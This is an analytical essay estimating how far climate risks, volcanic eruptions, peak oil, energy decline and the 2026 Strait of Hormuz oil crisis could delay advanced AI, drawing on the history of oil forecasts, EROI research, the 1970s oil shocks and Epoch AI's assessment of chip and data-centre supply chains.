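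Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke and Justin Ritchie replied in 2022 that climate research already paid too much attention to extreme outcomes, because so many studies assumed implausibly high emissions. Emissions trends since then support their claim that those assumptions were too high. Evans reports that carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, and the Energy Transitions Commission expects about 2.5°C of warming, close to the International Energy Agency's figure.

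But the criticism leaves open Kemp and colleagues' question about what 3°C would do to societies. Even with a central projection of 2.5°C, there is a real chance of 3°C, because the climate could respond more strongly to emissions than expected. Preston (2024), in *IPCC's Next Assessment Needs to Tackle the Complexities of Catastrophic Risk*, also calls high-end risk a gap in knowledge, although Preston worked on RAND's assessment. Toby Ord estimated a roughly 0.1% chance that climate change will destroy humanity or its potential within a century. A catastrophe severe enough to delay AI would be more likely, but nobody has a well-founded figure for it.

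### Collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north near the surface. The water cools, becomes denser, sinks and flows back south at depth. Rain and melting ice make this water less salty and therefore less dense, which weakens the sinking. The weaker current brings less salt north, so beyond some point the decline could sustain itself. A collapse would cool northern Europe by several degrees and shift tropical rains southwards, disrupting farming on several continents.

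In 2019 the IPCC called a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation this century "very unlikely", its term for a chance below 10%. In 2021 it had only medium confidence that no abrupt collapse would happen before 2100. Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen (2023) estimated from sea-surface temperatures that a collapse would come between 2025 and 2095, most likely around 2057. Their result depends on how well surface temperatures in one part of the ocean reflect the strength of the whole circulation. Jonathan Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a weakened circulation survived extreme warming in all 34 climate models they examined, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface.

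If a 10% chance of collapse were spread evenly over the rest of the century, the chance of one beginning would be about 4% within thirty years and 0.4% within three. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022) estimated that the circulation would then take about fifty years to shut down, with a range of 15 to 300. Even a collapse that began tomorrow could therefore do little to delay AI due in 2029, and AI due in the 2050s might also arrive before the worst effects.

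### Simultaneous harvest failures

Harvest failures do damage within a single season. Heat or drought can strike several major farming regions in the same year, either by chance or because El Niño or a slow-moving weather pattern links them. Exporting countries may then keep food for their own people, as Russia did when it banned grain exports after its 2010 heatwave. World prices can then rise much more than they would from the lost harvest alone.

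Michelle Tigchelaar and colleagues (2018) studied the four largest maize exporters, which then supplied most of the world's maize exports. The chance that all four would lose more than 10% of their crop in the same year was almost zero in the climate of the time. If farmers did not adapt, it would rise to 7% a year at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C. In 2015, a British and American task force studied smaller losses and estimated that by 2040, a food shock that used to happen once a century would happen at least once every thirty years.

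Most AI research would probably continue through such a year. Food is a small share of spending in rich countries, and Taiwan, which imports most of its food, could outbid poorer buyers. Poor importing countries would suffer far more, through hunger and perhaps unrest. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013) found that conflict between groups becomes about 14% more frequent when temperature or rainfall departs from normal by one standard deviation. Halvard Buhaug and colleagues disputed that result in 2014, partly because of how the study chose and combined its evidence. The danger for AI is a war or trade embargo that reaches a chip-producing region, which would delay it much longer than the lost harvest would.

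### Cooling after a very large eruption

A large volcanic eruption can throw sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms tiny droplets that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The cooling starts within months and mostly fades within two or three years. The 1815 eruption of Tambora, in Indonesia, cooled the planet by roughly half a degree. The following summer, snow fell in New England in June and harvests failed across western Europe.

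Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani (2022) estimated from ice cores that there is a one in six chance this century of an eruption at least as large as Tambora's. That is about 0.5% over three years, 2.5% over fourteen and 5% over thirty. Eruptions large enough to cause a much deeper and longer chill are far rarer. Willis and colleagues estimate that a supereruption happens about once in 15,000 years, or a 0.2% chance over thirty years.

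Unlike gradual warming, an eruption is as likely next year as in any later year. Half a degree of sudden cooling would shift rainfall and leave farmers no time to change their crops, even though it would only return the average temperature to that of recent decades. The effect on AI would depend mostly on food prices, trade and whether ash fell on an important industrial region. If an eruption like Tambora's delayed AI by six months, as a year without new chips might, the expected delay over thirty years of work would be about ten days.

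## Peak oil and the argument from energy decline

An energy shortage alone could delay advanced technology. Fossil fuels give industrial societies a large surplus of cheap energy. Some writers argue that this surplus will shrink as the best deposits run out, ending economic growth before transformative technology arrives. They expect oil to run short first. Peak oil is the point at which world oil production reaches its maximum and begins to fall because of depletion. Most forecasts of an early peak have failed, and where the main projections of 2026 show oil use falling, the cause is lower demand. Even a severe energy decline would delay AI due in 2029 by only about ten days, but it could delay a technology due in the 2050s by several years.

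### Why surplus energy matters

The physicist Richard Jones makes a cautious version of the argument in *Our faith in technology*. The essay argues against belief in the singularity, a future moment when machines more intelligent than people bring extremely rapid change. Jones notes that energy use per person in Britain rose from about 20 gigajoules in 1800 to 175 gigajoules by the 2000s, the equivalent of more than four tonnes of oil. Making ten tonnes of steel takes the energy in about eight tonnes of oil. Computing depends on the same supply, and Google chooses sites for its data centres much as aluminium companies choose sites for smelters, by looking for cheap and reliable power.

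Believers in the singularity often extrapolate from Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Jones regards the law as a target that companies coordinate to meet. If resource shortages or runaway climate change caused society to collapse, that coordination would stop, and so would the progress. Jones says this could happen but does not predict that it will.

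Other writers do expect a decline. Companies extract the easiest oil first, so each later barrel takes more money and energy to produce. Oil powers most of the world's trucks, ships, tractors and mining machines, including those that supply the makers of solar panels and wind turbines. If economic growth requires more energy each year, a shrinking supply would cause a long recession, and investors would give up on projects that take decades to pay off. They argue that higher prices would not solve the problem, because a price high enough to make the most difficult deposits profitable would cause a recession, which would bring the price back down. One supporter, writing in 2022, put the chance of a decline in available energy over the next few decades above 85% and thought the decline might prevent AGI from ever being built.

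### Hubbert's curve

The mathematics of peak oil began with M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell. Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, reasoned that because fossil fuels took 500 million years to form, the supply is fixed for practical purposes. Yearly production must start at zero and eventually return to zero, and the area under the production curve cannot exceed the amount that was in the ground. Exponential growth uses up such a supply quickly. The United States had produced 53 billion barrels of oil by the end of 1955, half of it in the previous 16 years.

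Forecasters usually draw the curve with a logistic equation:

yearly output = *k* × *Q* × (1 − *Q*/*U*)

*Q* is the oil produced so far, *U* is the total that people will ever recover, and *k* is the growth rate when the industry is young. Output is highest when half the oil is gone:

peak yearly output = *k* × *U* / 4

years until the peak = ln(*U*/*Q* − 1) / *k*

Wikipedia's *Hubbert peak theory* gives the growth rate for Hubbert's American forecasts as 6%, with a total of either 150 or 200 billion barrels. With these figures, the formulas put the peak at 2.25 billion barrels a year around 1965 or 3 billion around 1972, close to Hubbert's own dates of 1965 and 1970. An extra 50 billion barrels, almost as much as the country had ever produced, would delay the peak by only about seven years. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, because even very large discoveries gain little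 time when consumption is growing fast.

In his paper, Hubbert proposed replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power, which he thought had enough fuel for at least several centuries. He did not conclude that growth would end.

### Time needed to replace oil

Half a century later, the US Department of Energy commissioned a study of what would happen if the world did not prepare for the peak. *Peaking of World Oil Production* (Hirsch, Bezdek and Wendling, 2005) argued that the main difficulty was time. Americans owned about 210 million cars and light trucks, and replacing half the cars would normally take 10 to 15 years. Other measures, such as making liquid fuel from coal or natural gas and extracting more oil from old fields, would take 10 to 20 years of accelerated work to make a difference worldwide.

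*Peaking of World Oil Production* compared three crash programmes, begun when production peaked, ten years earlier or twenty years earlier. In the worst case, governments would wait for the peak and face a shortage of liquid fuel for two decades or longer. Starting ten years earlier would reduce the shortage, and starting twenty years earlier might avoid it. The study therefore recommended acting early, even though nobody knew the date of the peak.

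A twenty-year fuel shortage could delay research far more than a flood or a drought, because it would slow growth the whole time. However, the forecast depends on how quickly people can adopt substitutes, and Hirsch and colleagues considered only technologies that were on sale or close to it in 2005.

### Energy return on investment

Counting barrels overstates the energy available to society, because producing oil uses energy too. Energy return on investment (EROI) is the energy a source delivers divided by the energy spent to obtain it. The share left for everything else is

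share left for society = 1 − 1/EROI

| EROI | Share left for society | Energy produced to leave 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 102 |
| 20 | 95% | 105 |
| 10 | 90% | 111 |
| 5 | 80% | 125 |
| 2 | 50% | 200 |

A fall in EROI from 50 to 10 lowers the share of energy left for society to use by only eight percentage points, but a fall from 5 to 2 lowers it by thirty. Researchers call this the net energy cliff. Society might barely notice the decline in EROI for decades and then lose energy quickly.

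Louis Delannoy and colleagues estimated in 2021 that producing oil already used energy equal to about 15% of the energy in the oil, and that this would rise to about half by 2050. By the formula above, oil's EROI would fall from between 6 and 7 to about 2. Oil companies could then produce record amounts of oil while delivering less usable energy than before.

### How to measure EROI

Estimates for the same source differ widely because researchers disagree about which energy to count. In a 2014 review, Charles Hall, the ecologist who did most to develop the concept, and two colleagues found average values of about 20 for oil and gas, 18 for wind and 10 for solar panels. At those values, solar power leaves 90% of its energy for society and oil leaves 95%, a difference too small to end industrial civilisation.

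The comparison is also unfair to solar power. Analysts usually measure oil at the well, before it is refined or transported, while a solar panel delivers electricity that is ready to use. Paul Brockway and colleagues (2019) corrected for this by measuring fossil fuels at the point where they enter the economy as petrol, electricity or other finished products. This lowered the estimated EROI of fossil fuels from about 30 to about 6.

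Other researchers think that the usual figures overstate solar power's energy return because they leave out the storage it needs at night and in winter. Daniel Weißbach and colleagues (2013) estimated an EROI of 3.9 for solar panels in Germany, or only 1.6 with storage and spare capacity. They put wind at 16 without storage and 3.9 with it. An economy with an overall EROI of 1.6 would use more than 60% of its energy to obtain energy.

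In 2016, Ferruccio Ferroni and Robert Hopkirk went further, estimating the energy return of solar power in Switzerland and Germany at about 0.8, which means a panel would never produce as much energy as it required. Their calculation included estimates of the energy used for labour and finance. Marco Raugei and a large group of colleagues replied that the calculation counted some energy twice and relied on outdated information about panels. They put the corrected figure between about 7 and 10.

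There is a good case for counting storage, but how much is needed depends on the grid. A country with dams, nuclear plants or long transmission lines needs much less than one that runs on solar panels alone. The figures also go out of date as manufacturers learn to make panels with less silicon and electricity.

EROI also counts a unit of petrol as equal to a unit of electricity, although electricity usually does more work. A petrol car loses roughly three quarters of its fuel's energy as heat, while an electric car wastes far less. Evans reports that the International Energy Agency's (IEA) 2026 outlook is the first to focus strongly on "useful energy", the energy that moves a car or warms a room. An economy that switched from oil to electricity could therefore do the same work with a smaller total energy supply.

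### American oil after 1970

Hubbert's higher estimate, 200 billion barrels, was successful at first. American production peaked in 1970 at 3.5 billion barrels, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*, compared with the 3 billion Hubbert had predicted for that year. The peak also settled his long dispute with Vincent McKelvey of the US Geological Survey, which had expected far more oil. But accounts differ over how confident Hubbert was in the estimate. Wikipedia describes it as an upper bound that he considered optimistic, while AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest* reports that he thought 150 billion was too low and arbitrarily added 50 billion.

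The curve was much worse at predicting the decline. With a peak in 1970, it gives about 2.8 million barrels a day for 2008, when the United States produced 5 million, partly from Alaska and deep water. For 2024 it gives 1.2 million, but production was about 13.2 million, eleven times as much and well above the 1970 record.

Most of the difference came from shale, a rock too dense for oil to flow through it into an ordinary well. Companies learned to drill sideways through it and crack it with high-pressure fluid. Shale wells lose as much as 90% of their output in three years, and the industry lost money on them for more than a decade. American oil production set a new record in 2023, three years after nearly two thirds of the American energy executives who answered a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas thought it had peaked for good.

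Hubbert's own paper contains an example of this. Oil production in Illinois first peaked after geologists drilled the deposits they could detect from the surface, then fell for about 25 years. In 1937 explorers began using the seismograph, which detects underground rock layers, and by 1940 the state had reached a second, much higher peak. Hubbert knew that production could peak more than once. Anyone who forecasts from a single curve assumes that nobody will find another way to reach the oil.

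### World forecasts

Forecasts for the world failed in a similar way. Hubbert assumed that 1,250 billion barrels of oil could be recovered in total, and he expected production to peak at about 12.5 billion barrels a year around 2000. The world produced roughly twice that much in 2000, and its cumulative use has since exceeded his total.

Hirsch and colleagues listed twelve predictions of when oil production would peak, five of which put the peak at or before about 2010. Total oil supply kept growing. World consumption was just under 80 million barrels a day in 2003. The IEA expects supply to exceed 110 million barrels a day in 2027, despite the war that closed the Strait of Hormuz, according to Gulf News (2026).

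The early forecasts concerned conventional oil, which flows from ordinary wells. The IEA dates the peak of conventional crude to 2008, within the range that the pessimists had given. A peak within that range makes the failure of the wider argument clearer, because the decades of shortage that Hirsch and colleagues expected from a late start did not follow. Shale, heavy oil and liquids from natural gas filled the gap instead.

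A more recent prediction fared no better. Around 2020 the oil company Total warned that underinvestment could leave the world short of 10 million barrels a day by 2025. In 2025 the IEA expected supply to grow by 3.1 million barrels a day and demand by less than 800,000, and described the result as "bloated market balances", according to bne IntelliNews' *The Age of Electricity is here*.

Broader models of decline are harder to test. The 1972 book *The Limits to Growth* simulated population, industry, pollution and resources, and in several of its scenarios industrial output collapsed in the twenty-first century. In 2020, Gaya Herrington compared the scenarios with later data and found that two fitted best. One ends in collapse, and the other, which assumes rapid technical progress, ends in a milder decline. The two hardly differ before about 2020, so the data cannot yet show which is more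 accurate. Neither allows for replacing fossil fuels with renewable energy, as many countries are now doing.

### Cheap solar power and batteries

Solar power has changed most since the argument was first made. Jones thought solar was the only renewable source that could power a large industrial society, but that existing panels were too expensive and manufacturers could not make nearly enough of them. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that electricity from new large solar plants cost 90% less in 2023 than in 2010. The price of lithium-ion batteries fell by about as much over a similar period.

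Production has grown too. In 2024 the world added about 632 gigawatts of generating capacity, of which only 47 gigawatts was non-renewable. Most of the new capacity was solar, which produces much less over a year than it would if it always ran at maximum output, but renewables together still supplied most of the growth in generation. Renewables are on track to overtake coal as the largest source of electricity in 2026, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*.

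The falling price of solar panels is a serious problem for the energy-decline argument. If panels took nearly as much energy to make as they returned, manufacturers could hardly sell them so cheaply, because they would have to pay for that energy. Subsidies and cheap Chinese coal power explain part of the low price, but they cannot plausibly explain a 90% fall.

### Replacing oil

Economists usually reply to fears of depletion that scarcity raises prices, and high prices make people use less and look for substitutes. The technology writer Brian Wang made this case in a response to Jones's essay, predicting that a managed shift to biofuels, nuclear power and renewables would prevent an oil shortage from causing a collapse. The growth of shale and the spread of electric cars support Wang's view.

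AI also depends on oil less than most industries do. Data centres run on electricity, and oil generates less than 3% of the world's electricity. Data centres need some oil for construction, shipping and backup generators, but their owners could outbid most other users for it. The world uses energy at a rate of almost 20 terawatts. AI compute drawing 50 gigawatts would use about 0.25% of that, so a society with a shrinking energy supply could still choose to expand AI. Whether power stations and grids can grow fast enough is a separate problem.

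In the past, it was less clear how much energy advanced AI would need. Anders Sandberg wrote in *Energy requirements of the singularity* that superintelligence might need little energy if it depended mainly on clever insights, but a lot if it required something like a huge deep-learning project. So far, AI has taken the more energy-intensive path.

Supporters of the energy-decline argument have three main answers, concerning minerals, speed and diesel. On the first, Simon Michaux of the Geological Survey of Finland calculated that replacing fossil fuels would take 221,594 new power plants, almost five times the number that existed in 2018, and more of several metals than known reserves contain. The number of plants is so high partly because many would be small solar farms. Much of the demand for metal comes from his assumption that batteries would store four weeks of wind and solar power,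 which few other planners consider necessary. Manufacturers can also change materials, and some battery makers have replaced nickel and cobalt with iron and phosphate. Copper is harder to replace, and a new mine typically takes 7 to 15 years to start production.

The objection about speed is stronger. Past energy transitions took 50 to 70 years, and fossil fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's energy. About a fifth of new cars sold in 2024 were electric, but cars last so long that most of those on the road still burn oil. Hirsch and colleagues estimated that replacing half the fleet takes 10 to 15 years, and this applies to electric cars as well. If oil production fell suddenly, substitutes could not replace the lost oil within a few years.

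Diesel is especially hard to replace because heavy trucks, ships and mining machines need a compact source of energy. In 2015 Alice Friedemann argued in *When Trucks Stop Running* that batteries were too heavy for long-distance freight, and most of the electric truck makers covered in the book later failed. Electric trucks have improved since then, and in 2025 they made up more than a fifth of new heavy trucks in China. Long-distance shipping and remote mines remain harder to electrify, but they could keep using oil for decades if cars needed less of it.

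### The IEA's scenarios

In the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* scenarios for the coming decades, oil use falls only where policy or cheaper alternatives reduce demand. Evans explains that the current-policies scenario counts only measures that governments have already enacted or put into force, while the stated-policies scenario also includes firm plans. A third scenario works backwards from the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C by 2100.

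Under stated policies, the world uses just over 101 million barrels of oil a day in 2035. The IEA added a case in which governments respond to the Hormuz crisis by moving faster towards electricity and efficiency. In that case, demand falls to 97 million barrels a day in 2035 and 85 million in 2050, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*. Electric vehicles alone save more than 11 million barrels a day. Electricity's share of final energy use approaches 30% by 2035 under stated policies, up from about 23%.

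Evans reports that the crisis changed the main scenarios little from the year before, and that renewables become the largest source of energy only in the early 2040s. Beer (2026), in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*, notes that fossil fuel demand falls only incrementally in four of the five scenarios. In the 2025 edition, oil demand under current policies kept growing and reached 113 million barrels a day in 2050, according to the Institute for Energy Research, an American group that favours fossil fuels. Meeting that demand would take nearly a trillion barrels over 25 years, so the IEA evidently does not expect depletion to prevent it.

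These scenarios are weaker evidence against peak oil than they appear. IEA head Fatih Birol said that none of them is a forecast, according to Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026). They mostly start with demand and assume that companies will invest enough to meet it. The agency also faced political pressure, and it restored the current-policies scenario in 2025 after the United States, its largest contributor, threatened to leave over its forecasts, according to DieselNet.

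Underinvestment is the more realistic worry. In 2025 the IEA warned that output from existing fields was falling faster than before, and estimated that world oil production would drop by about 8% a year if companies stopped investing in them. Demand falls more slowly in the Hormuz response case, by less than 1% a year between 2035 and 2050. Companies that expected demand to disappear might invest too little and cause a shortage, even with plenty of oil still in the ground. Higher prices would eventually attract new investment, but developing a large field can take many years.

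### The delay if the pessimists are right

Suppose that the total energy supply begins to fall by 1% a year and that its average EROI falls steadily from 20 to 5 over thirty years. The energy left for society would change as follows:

| Years from now | Energy produced | EROI | Energy left for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% lower | 18.5 | 3% lower |
| 14 | 13% lower | 13 | 16% lower |
| 30 | 26% lower | 5 | 38% lower |

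If AI investment fell in proportion and would otherwise have grown by 66% a year, after three years it would be less than four weeks behind its original path. Assuming that each year of lost growth in compute delays progress by four to six months, AI would arrive about ten days late. Over thirty years, if investment would otherwise have grown by 5% a year, it would fall almost ten years behind and AI would arrive three to five years late.

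A forecaster who gave this scenario a 5% chance would add two to three months to the expected date of a technology thirty years away, while one who gave it 85% would add about three to four years. Past failed forecasts and the fall in solar costs make the lower probability much easier to defend.

The true delay could be shorter, because governments might reserve energy for AI if they thought AI would help them find more. It could also be much longer, because investment often falls further than output in a recession. If growth stopped altogether, investors might never fund the remaining work.

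## What sudden fuel shortages do to technology

A sudden fuel shortage cuts the oil supply in weeks as much as depletion would in decades. The oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 came at the start of a long slowdown in productivity, but computer chips kept improving at their usual pace. The crisis in the Strait of Hormuz lowered the world's oil supply by about 7% for seven months of 2026, but Nvidia's revenue still doubled, and the crisis has probably delayed AI by less than a month.

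### The oil shocks of 1973 and 1979

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling oil to the United States. The economist James Hamilton calculates that their production fell by 4.4 million barrels a day between September and November, or 7.5% of world oil production. The price of oil roughly quadrupled, from about $3 a barrel to almost $12. American economic output fell by about 3% in the recession that followed.

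The second shock began in late 1978 with strikes in Iran's oil fields. Iranian production fell by an amount equal to about 7% of world production, although Saudi Arabia and others made up part of the loss. Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980 cut supply further. The price of oil more than doubled between 1978 and 1981. Along with other causes, this pushed inflation so high that the US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate above 19%.

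American output per hour of work grew by about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, but only about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995. By 1995, it was 24% below its old trend, or about ten years behind. If the oil shocks caused the whole slowdown, a few months of missing oil led to that ten-year delay.

### How much of the slowdown oil caused

Simple arithmetic suggests that oil should have mattered little:

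output lost = oil's share of costs × share of oil lost

If oil made up 4% of the economy's costs, losing 7.5% of it would lower output by 0.3%. That is a tenth of the fall in output during the recession, and the loss would not affect later growth. Either the oil shocks did most of their damage indirectly, or something else caused the downturn.

In 1979 Edward Denison, an economist who studied the sources of growth, went through 17 explanations for the productivity slowdown. He judged that energy had played a small part and that most of the slowdown was a mystery. Dale Jorgenson of Harvard disagreed. He found that technical progress in most American industries had depended on using more energy, so expensive energy would slow that progress. Martin Baily suggested in 1981 that the oil shocks had made many existing machines uneconomic, because engineers had designed them for cheap fuel.

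Oil prices collapsed in 1986, but productivity growth stayed slow for almost another ten years, which is evidence against oil as the main cause of the slowdown. Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Mark Watson found in 1997 that central banks caused much of the harm from oil shocks by raising interest rates in response. Robert Barsky and Lutz Kilian argued in 2001 that loose monetary policy explained much of the inflation and recession of the 1970s, and even part of the rise in oil prices.

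The best evidence that oil shocks slowed productivity growth in the 1970s comes from comparing industries. In a 2004 retrospective, Nordhaus found that the slowdown was worst in industries that depended most on energy, such as pipelines, electricity, motor vehicles and air travel. Oil probably explains a good part of the slowdown in that decade, but it doesn't explain the next fifteen years well.

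### Research and computing in the 1970s

After adjusting for inflation, American spending on research and development fell slightly in 1974 and 1975, then recovered. As a share of the economy, it had been falling since the mid-1960s, mainly because the government was spending less on space and defence. The share rose again from the late 1970s, through the second oil shock. Part of the increase went to energy research, which the shocks had made a priority.

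Chipmakers suffered in the recession. Intel laid off nearly a third of its staff in 1974, but in the same year it released the 8080, the processor used in the first popular personal computer. The number of transistors on Intel's leading processors rose from 2,300 in 1971 to 29,000 in 1978 and 134,000 in 1982. It doubled every 1.9 years in the first period and every 1.8 years in the second, so neither shock visibly slowed the growth. Three processors are a small sample, but even a one-year delay would be visible in these figures.

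AI research did lose much of its funding in the mid-1970s, but for reasons unrelated to fuel shortages. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill had written a scathing review of the field for the government in 1973. In the United States, Congress had told the Defense Department to fund work with clearer military uses.

Nuclear power had a much worse decade. American utilities cancelled orders for more than a hundred reactors, partly because expensive energy had slowed the growth in electricity demand and partly because high interest rates made reactors too costly to build. New safety rules and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also contributed. A modern AI data centre resembles both technologies, since it is full of chips but, like a reactor, costs billions of dollars before it earns anything.

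### The course of the Hormuz crisis

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. About 20 million barrels of oil a day had passed through it, along with a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG). By mid-March the flow of oil had almost stopped. Gulf producers, with little storage left, had cut output by at least 10 million barrels a day, according to Oil & Gas Journal. In May the cuts passed 14 million barrels a day, and the producers' total losses exceeded a billion barrels, Zawya reported.

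On 11 March, IEA members agreed to release 400 million barrels from their emergency reserves, the largest release ever, according to the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026). That would replace a loss of 8 million barrels a day for 50 days.

Two truces followed, one on 8 April and a broader agreement on 17 June, according to Strategic Energy Map's crisis log, *Energy infrastructure news* (2026). Tankers began to move again, and MarineLink's *Oil Climbs on US-Iran Deal Uncertainty* (2026) reports that oil cost only $73 a barrel by 7 July. The truce then collapsed within a day or so, the United States blockaded Iran's ports, and oil reached $105 on 23 July. The IEA reported in August that the world had drawn down its observed stocks by 410 million barrels, or about 5%, by the end of July.

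The fighting also threatened the routes that bypass the strait. The Houthis, an Iran-allied armed movement in Yemen, attacked Saudi tankers in the Red Sea. In September, drones launched from Iraq shut the pipeline that carries Saudi oil across the country to the Red Sea coast. It restarted after about eleven days and was running at half its capacity by the end of the month.

Between March and September, the world's oil supply averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, a total of about 1.7 billion barrels, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). In October the year-on-year gap narrowed to 2.9 million barrels a day, and supply exceeded demand for the first time since the war began.

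Gulf oil exports stayed above 80% of their pre-war level in November (Pan, *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount*, 2026), but two more tankers caught fire after hitting mines on 1 December. Some owners send tankers through the strait at night with their tracking systems and mobile phones off, then transfer the oil to other ships in the Gulf of Oman. The oil price was $93 on 3 December, about 30% higher than before the war (Ship & Bunker, *Investors Break Oil Gains Pattern As Glut Signs Persist*, 2026).

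Gas has recovered more slowly. Qatar, which ships nearly all the Gulf's LNG, was loading only about half its usual amount in early November, according to Bloomberg's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026). Strikes on the Ras Laffan complex in March knocked out about 17% of Qatar's LNG capacity, or roughly 3% of the world's. Qatar's energy minister now expects the damaged units to restart by mid-2029, ahead of schedule (Cabral, *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule*, 2026).

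IEA head Fatih Birol wrote that the crisis "dwarfs the scale of the oil shocks of the 1970s", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Mideast crisis ‘largest threat’ to energy security ever*. The claim holds for the number of barrels lost and how long the loss lasted. The crisis also cut off a fifth of the world's LNG, which the 1970s shocks did not. As a share of world oil supply, however, the average loss in 2026 was about 7.4%, almost the same as in 1973. Prices peaked about 60% above their pre-war level, whereas they quadrupled in 1973 and 1974.

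The world was better protected this time than in 1973. It now uses less than half as much oil per unit of economic output, and oil generates less than 3% of its electricity, down from about a quarter. Governments had built up emergency reserves in response to the first shock, and China imported less oil.

### Epoch AI's forecast

Six weeks into the war, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) considered what would happen if the strait stayed closed for many more months. It concluded that the war probably would not derail the growth of AI compute, unless it escalated dramatically. It rated the risks as follows:

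| Part of the AI supply chain | Main threat | Risk of disruption | Importance to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories in Asia | Energy, helium | Low | Critical |
| Data centres in the United States | Energy | Low | High |
| Data centres in Europe and the rest of Asia | Energy | Medium | Medium |
| Data centres in the Gulf | Attacks, political risk | Medium to high | Medium |
| Investment from the Gulf | Lost oil income, caution | High | Medium to high |

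The forecast is reassuring because the most important parts of the supply chain face the lowest risk. The forecast depends most on the first row, since almost all advanced AI chips come from Taiwan and much of their memory comes from South Korea.

### Power for chip factories

Taiwan, South Korea and Japan each get 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas, and they import nearly all of it as LNG. By April, gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70%. Prices in the United States hardly moved, because the country produces more gas than it uses. Its export terminals were already at capacity, so foreign buyers could not bid for more of its gas.

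Chipmakers can afford very expensive power. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's electricity. Epoch AI estimates that this cost about $3 billion, or roughly 3% of TSMC's revenue, while the company's operating profit is more than half of its revenue. A simple formula shows how much room that leaves:

new profit margin = *m* − *e* × (*p* − 1)

Here *m* is the old margin, *e* is energy's share of revenue and *p* is the new power price as a multiple of the old one. With a margin of 50% and an energy share of 3%, a 70% rise in power prices would lower the margin to about 48%. Prices would have to reach almost 18 times their old level to wipe out the profit. TSMC could also pass the cost on to Nvidia, which earns a gross margin of 70% to 75%. Suppliers receive about $10,000 for a chip that Nvidia sells for $40,000. If energy is 3% of that $10,000, doubling the power price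 adds $300.

Even pessimistic forecasts of gas prices were far below the level that would threaten TSMC. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies estimated that a year-long closure could push European gas to $40 per million British thermal units, nearly four times the pre-war price. Europe paid more than that in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and its most profitable factories mostly kept running.

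A physical shortage would be harder to handle than a high price. Taiwan closed its last nuclear reactor in 2025 and stores only enough LNG for about eleven days of normal use. If gas supplies 40% of its electricity, losing a quarter of that gas would cut electricity by 10%, slightly more than TSMC uses. The government would have to decide whose power to cut. Epoch AI suspects the government would put chip factories ahead of other businesses, and thinks the United States would help Taiwan find gas because American companies need the chips. Taiwan's government said that a "major" LNG producer had already promised to meet its needs.

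This is the least certain step in the argument. Taiwan already subsidises household electricity at the expense of industry, and Austin's utility cut power to the city's chip factories in 2021 to keep homes supplied. But Taiwan's economy depends on chips far more than Texas's does.

### Helium and metals

Chip factories use helium to cool wafers and keep other gases away from them. The Gulf supplies about a third of the world's helium, nearly all of it from Qatar, which separates it from natural gas at Ras Laffan. The closure therefore cut off a larger share of the world's helium than of its oil or LNG.

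Chipmakers use about 24% of the world's helium, by one estimate that Epoch AI cites. If a third of the supply were lost, the remaining 67% would still be almost three times what they need, provided they could outbid hospitals, laboratories and other buyers. Experts told *The New York Times* that they expected chipmakers to manage this, though with some transport problems. Helium arrives in special containers and slowly boils away, so companies can't easily stockpile several years' supply. South Korea said in the spring that it had enough to last through June, and its memory makers were looking for more in the United States, which produces about another third of the world's helium.

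The Gulf also makes roughly a tenth of the world's aluminium, which goes into power lines and some transformers. A higher aluminium price would hardly affect an AI company, since metal is a tiny part of a data centre's cost. But a manufacturer that had to wait for metal could hold up a whole site, because chips are useless until they have a grid connection. Epoch AI did not study transformers or metals in detail, but it expected the same economics to apply to them as to chips and data centres.

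### Data centres and Gulf money

Energy is a larger cost for data centres than for chip factories, but a finished data centre would rarely shut down to save energy. In a year, an Nvidia H100 chip uses about $1,000 of electricity at American prices and can earn its owner more than $15,000 in rent. A 70% rise in electricity prices would add about $700 to the owner's costs.

Planned data centres are more vulnerable. Some smaller cloud companies have weak finances, and Epoch AI thought that a 10% to 20% rise in total costs could stop some projects in Europe and Asia. Some of these projects would move to the United States instead, and Nvidia could cut its prices to keep others viable. Even so, Epoch AI considered it plausible that a long energy shock would slow the growth of compute at least moderately.

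Iran attacked Amazon and Oracle data centres in the Gulf, damaging Amazon's badly enough to interrupt its services. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a data centre that OpenAI's partners are building with a planned capacity of more than one gigawatt at first and five eventually. Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres, because its economies produce only about 2% of world output.

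Suppose that the whole 10% disappeared and nobody built replacements elsewhere:

lag in compute = ln(1/0.9) / ln 2.5 = 0.11 years

The world's compute would be about six weeks behind schedule, which would delay AI by two to three weeks.

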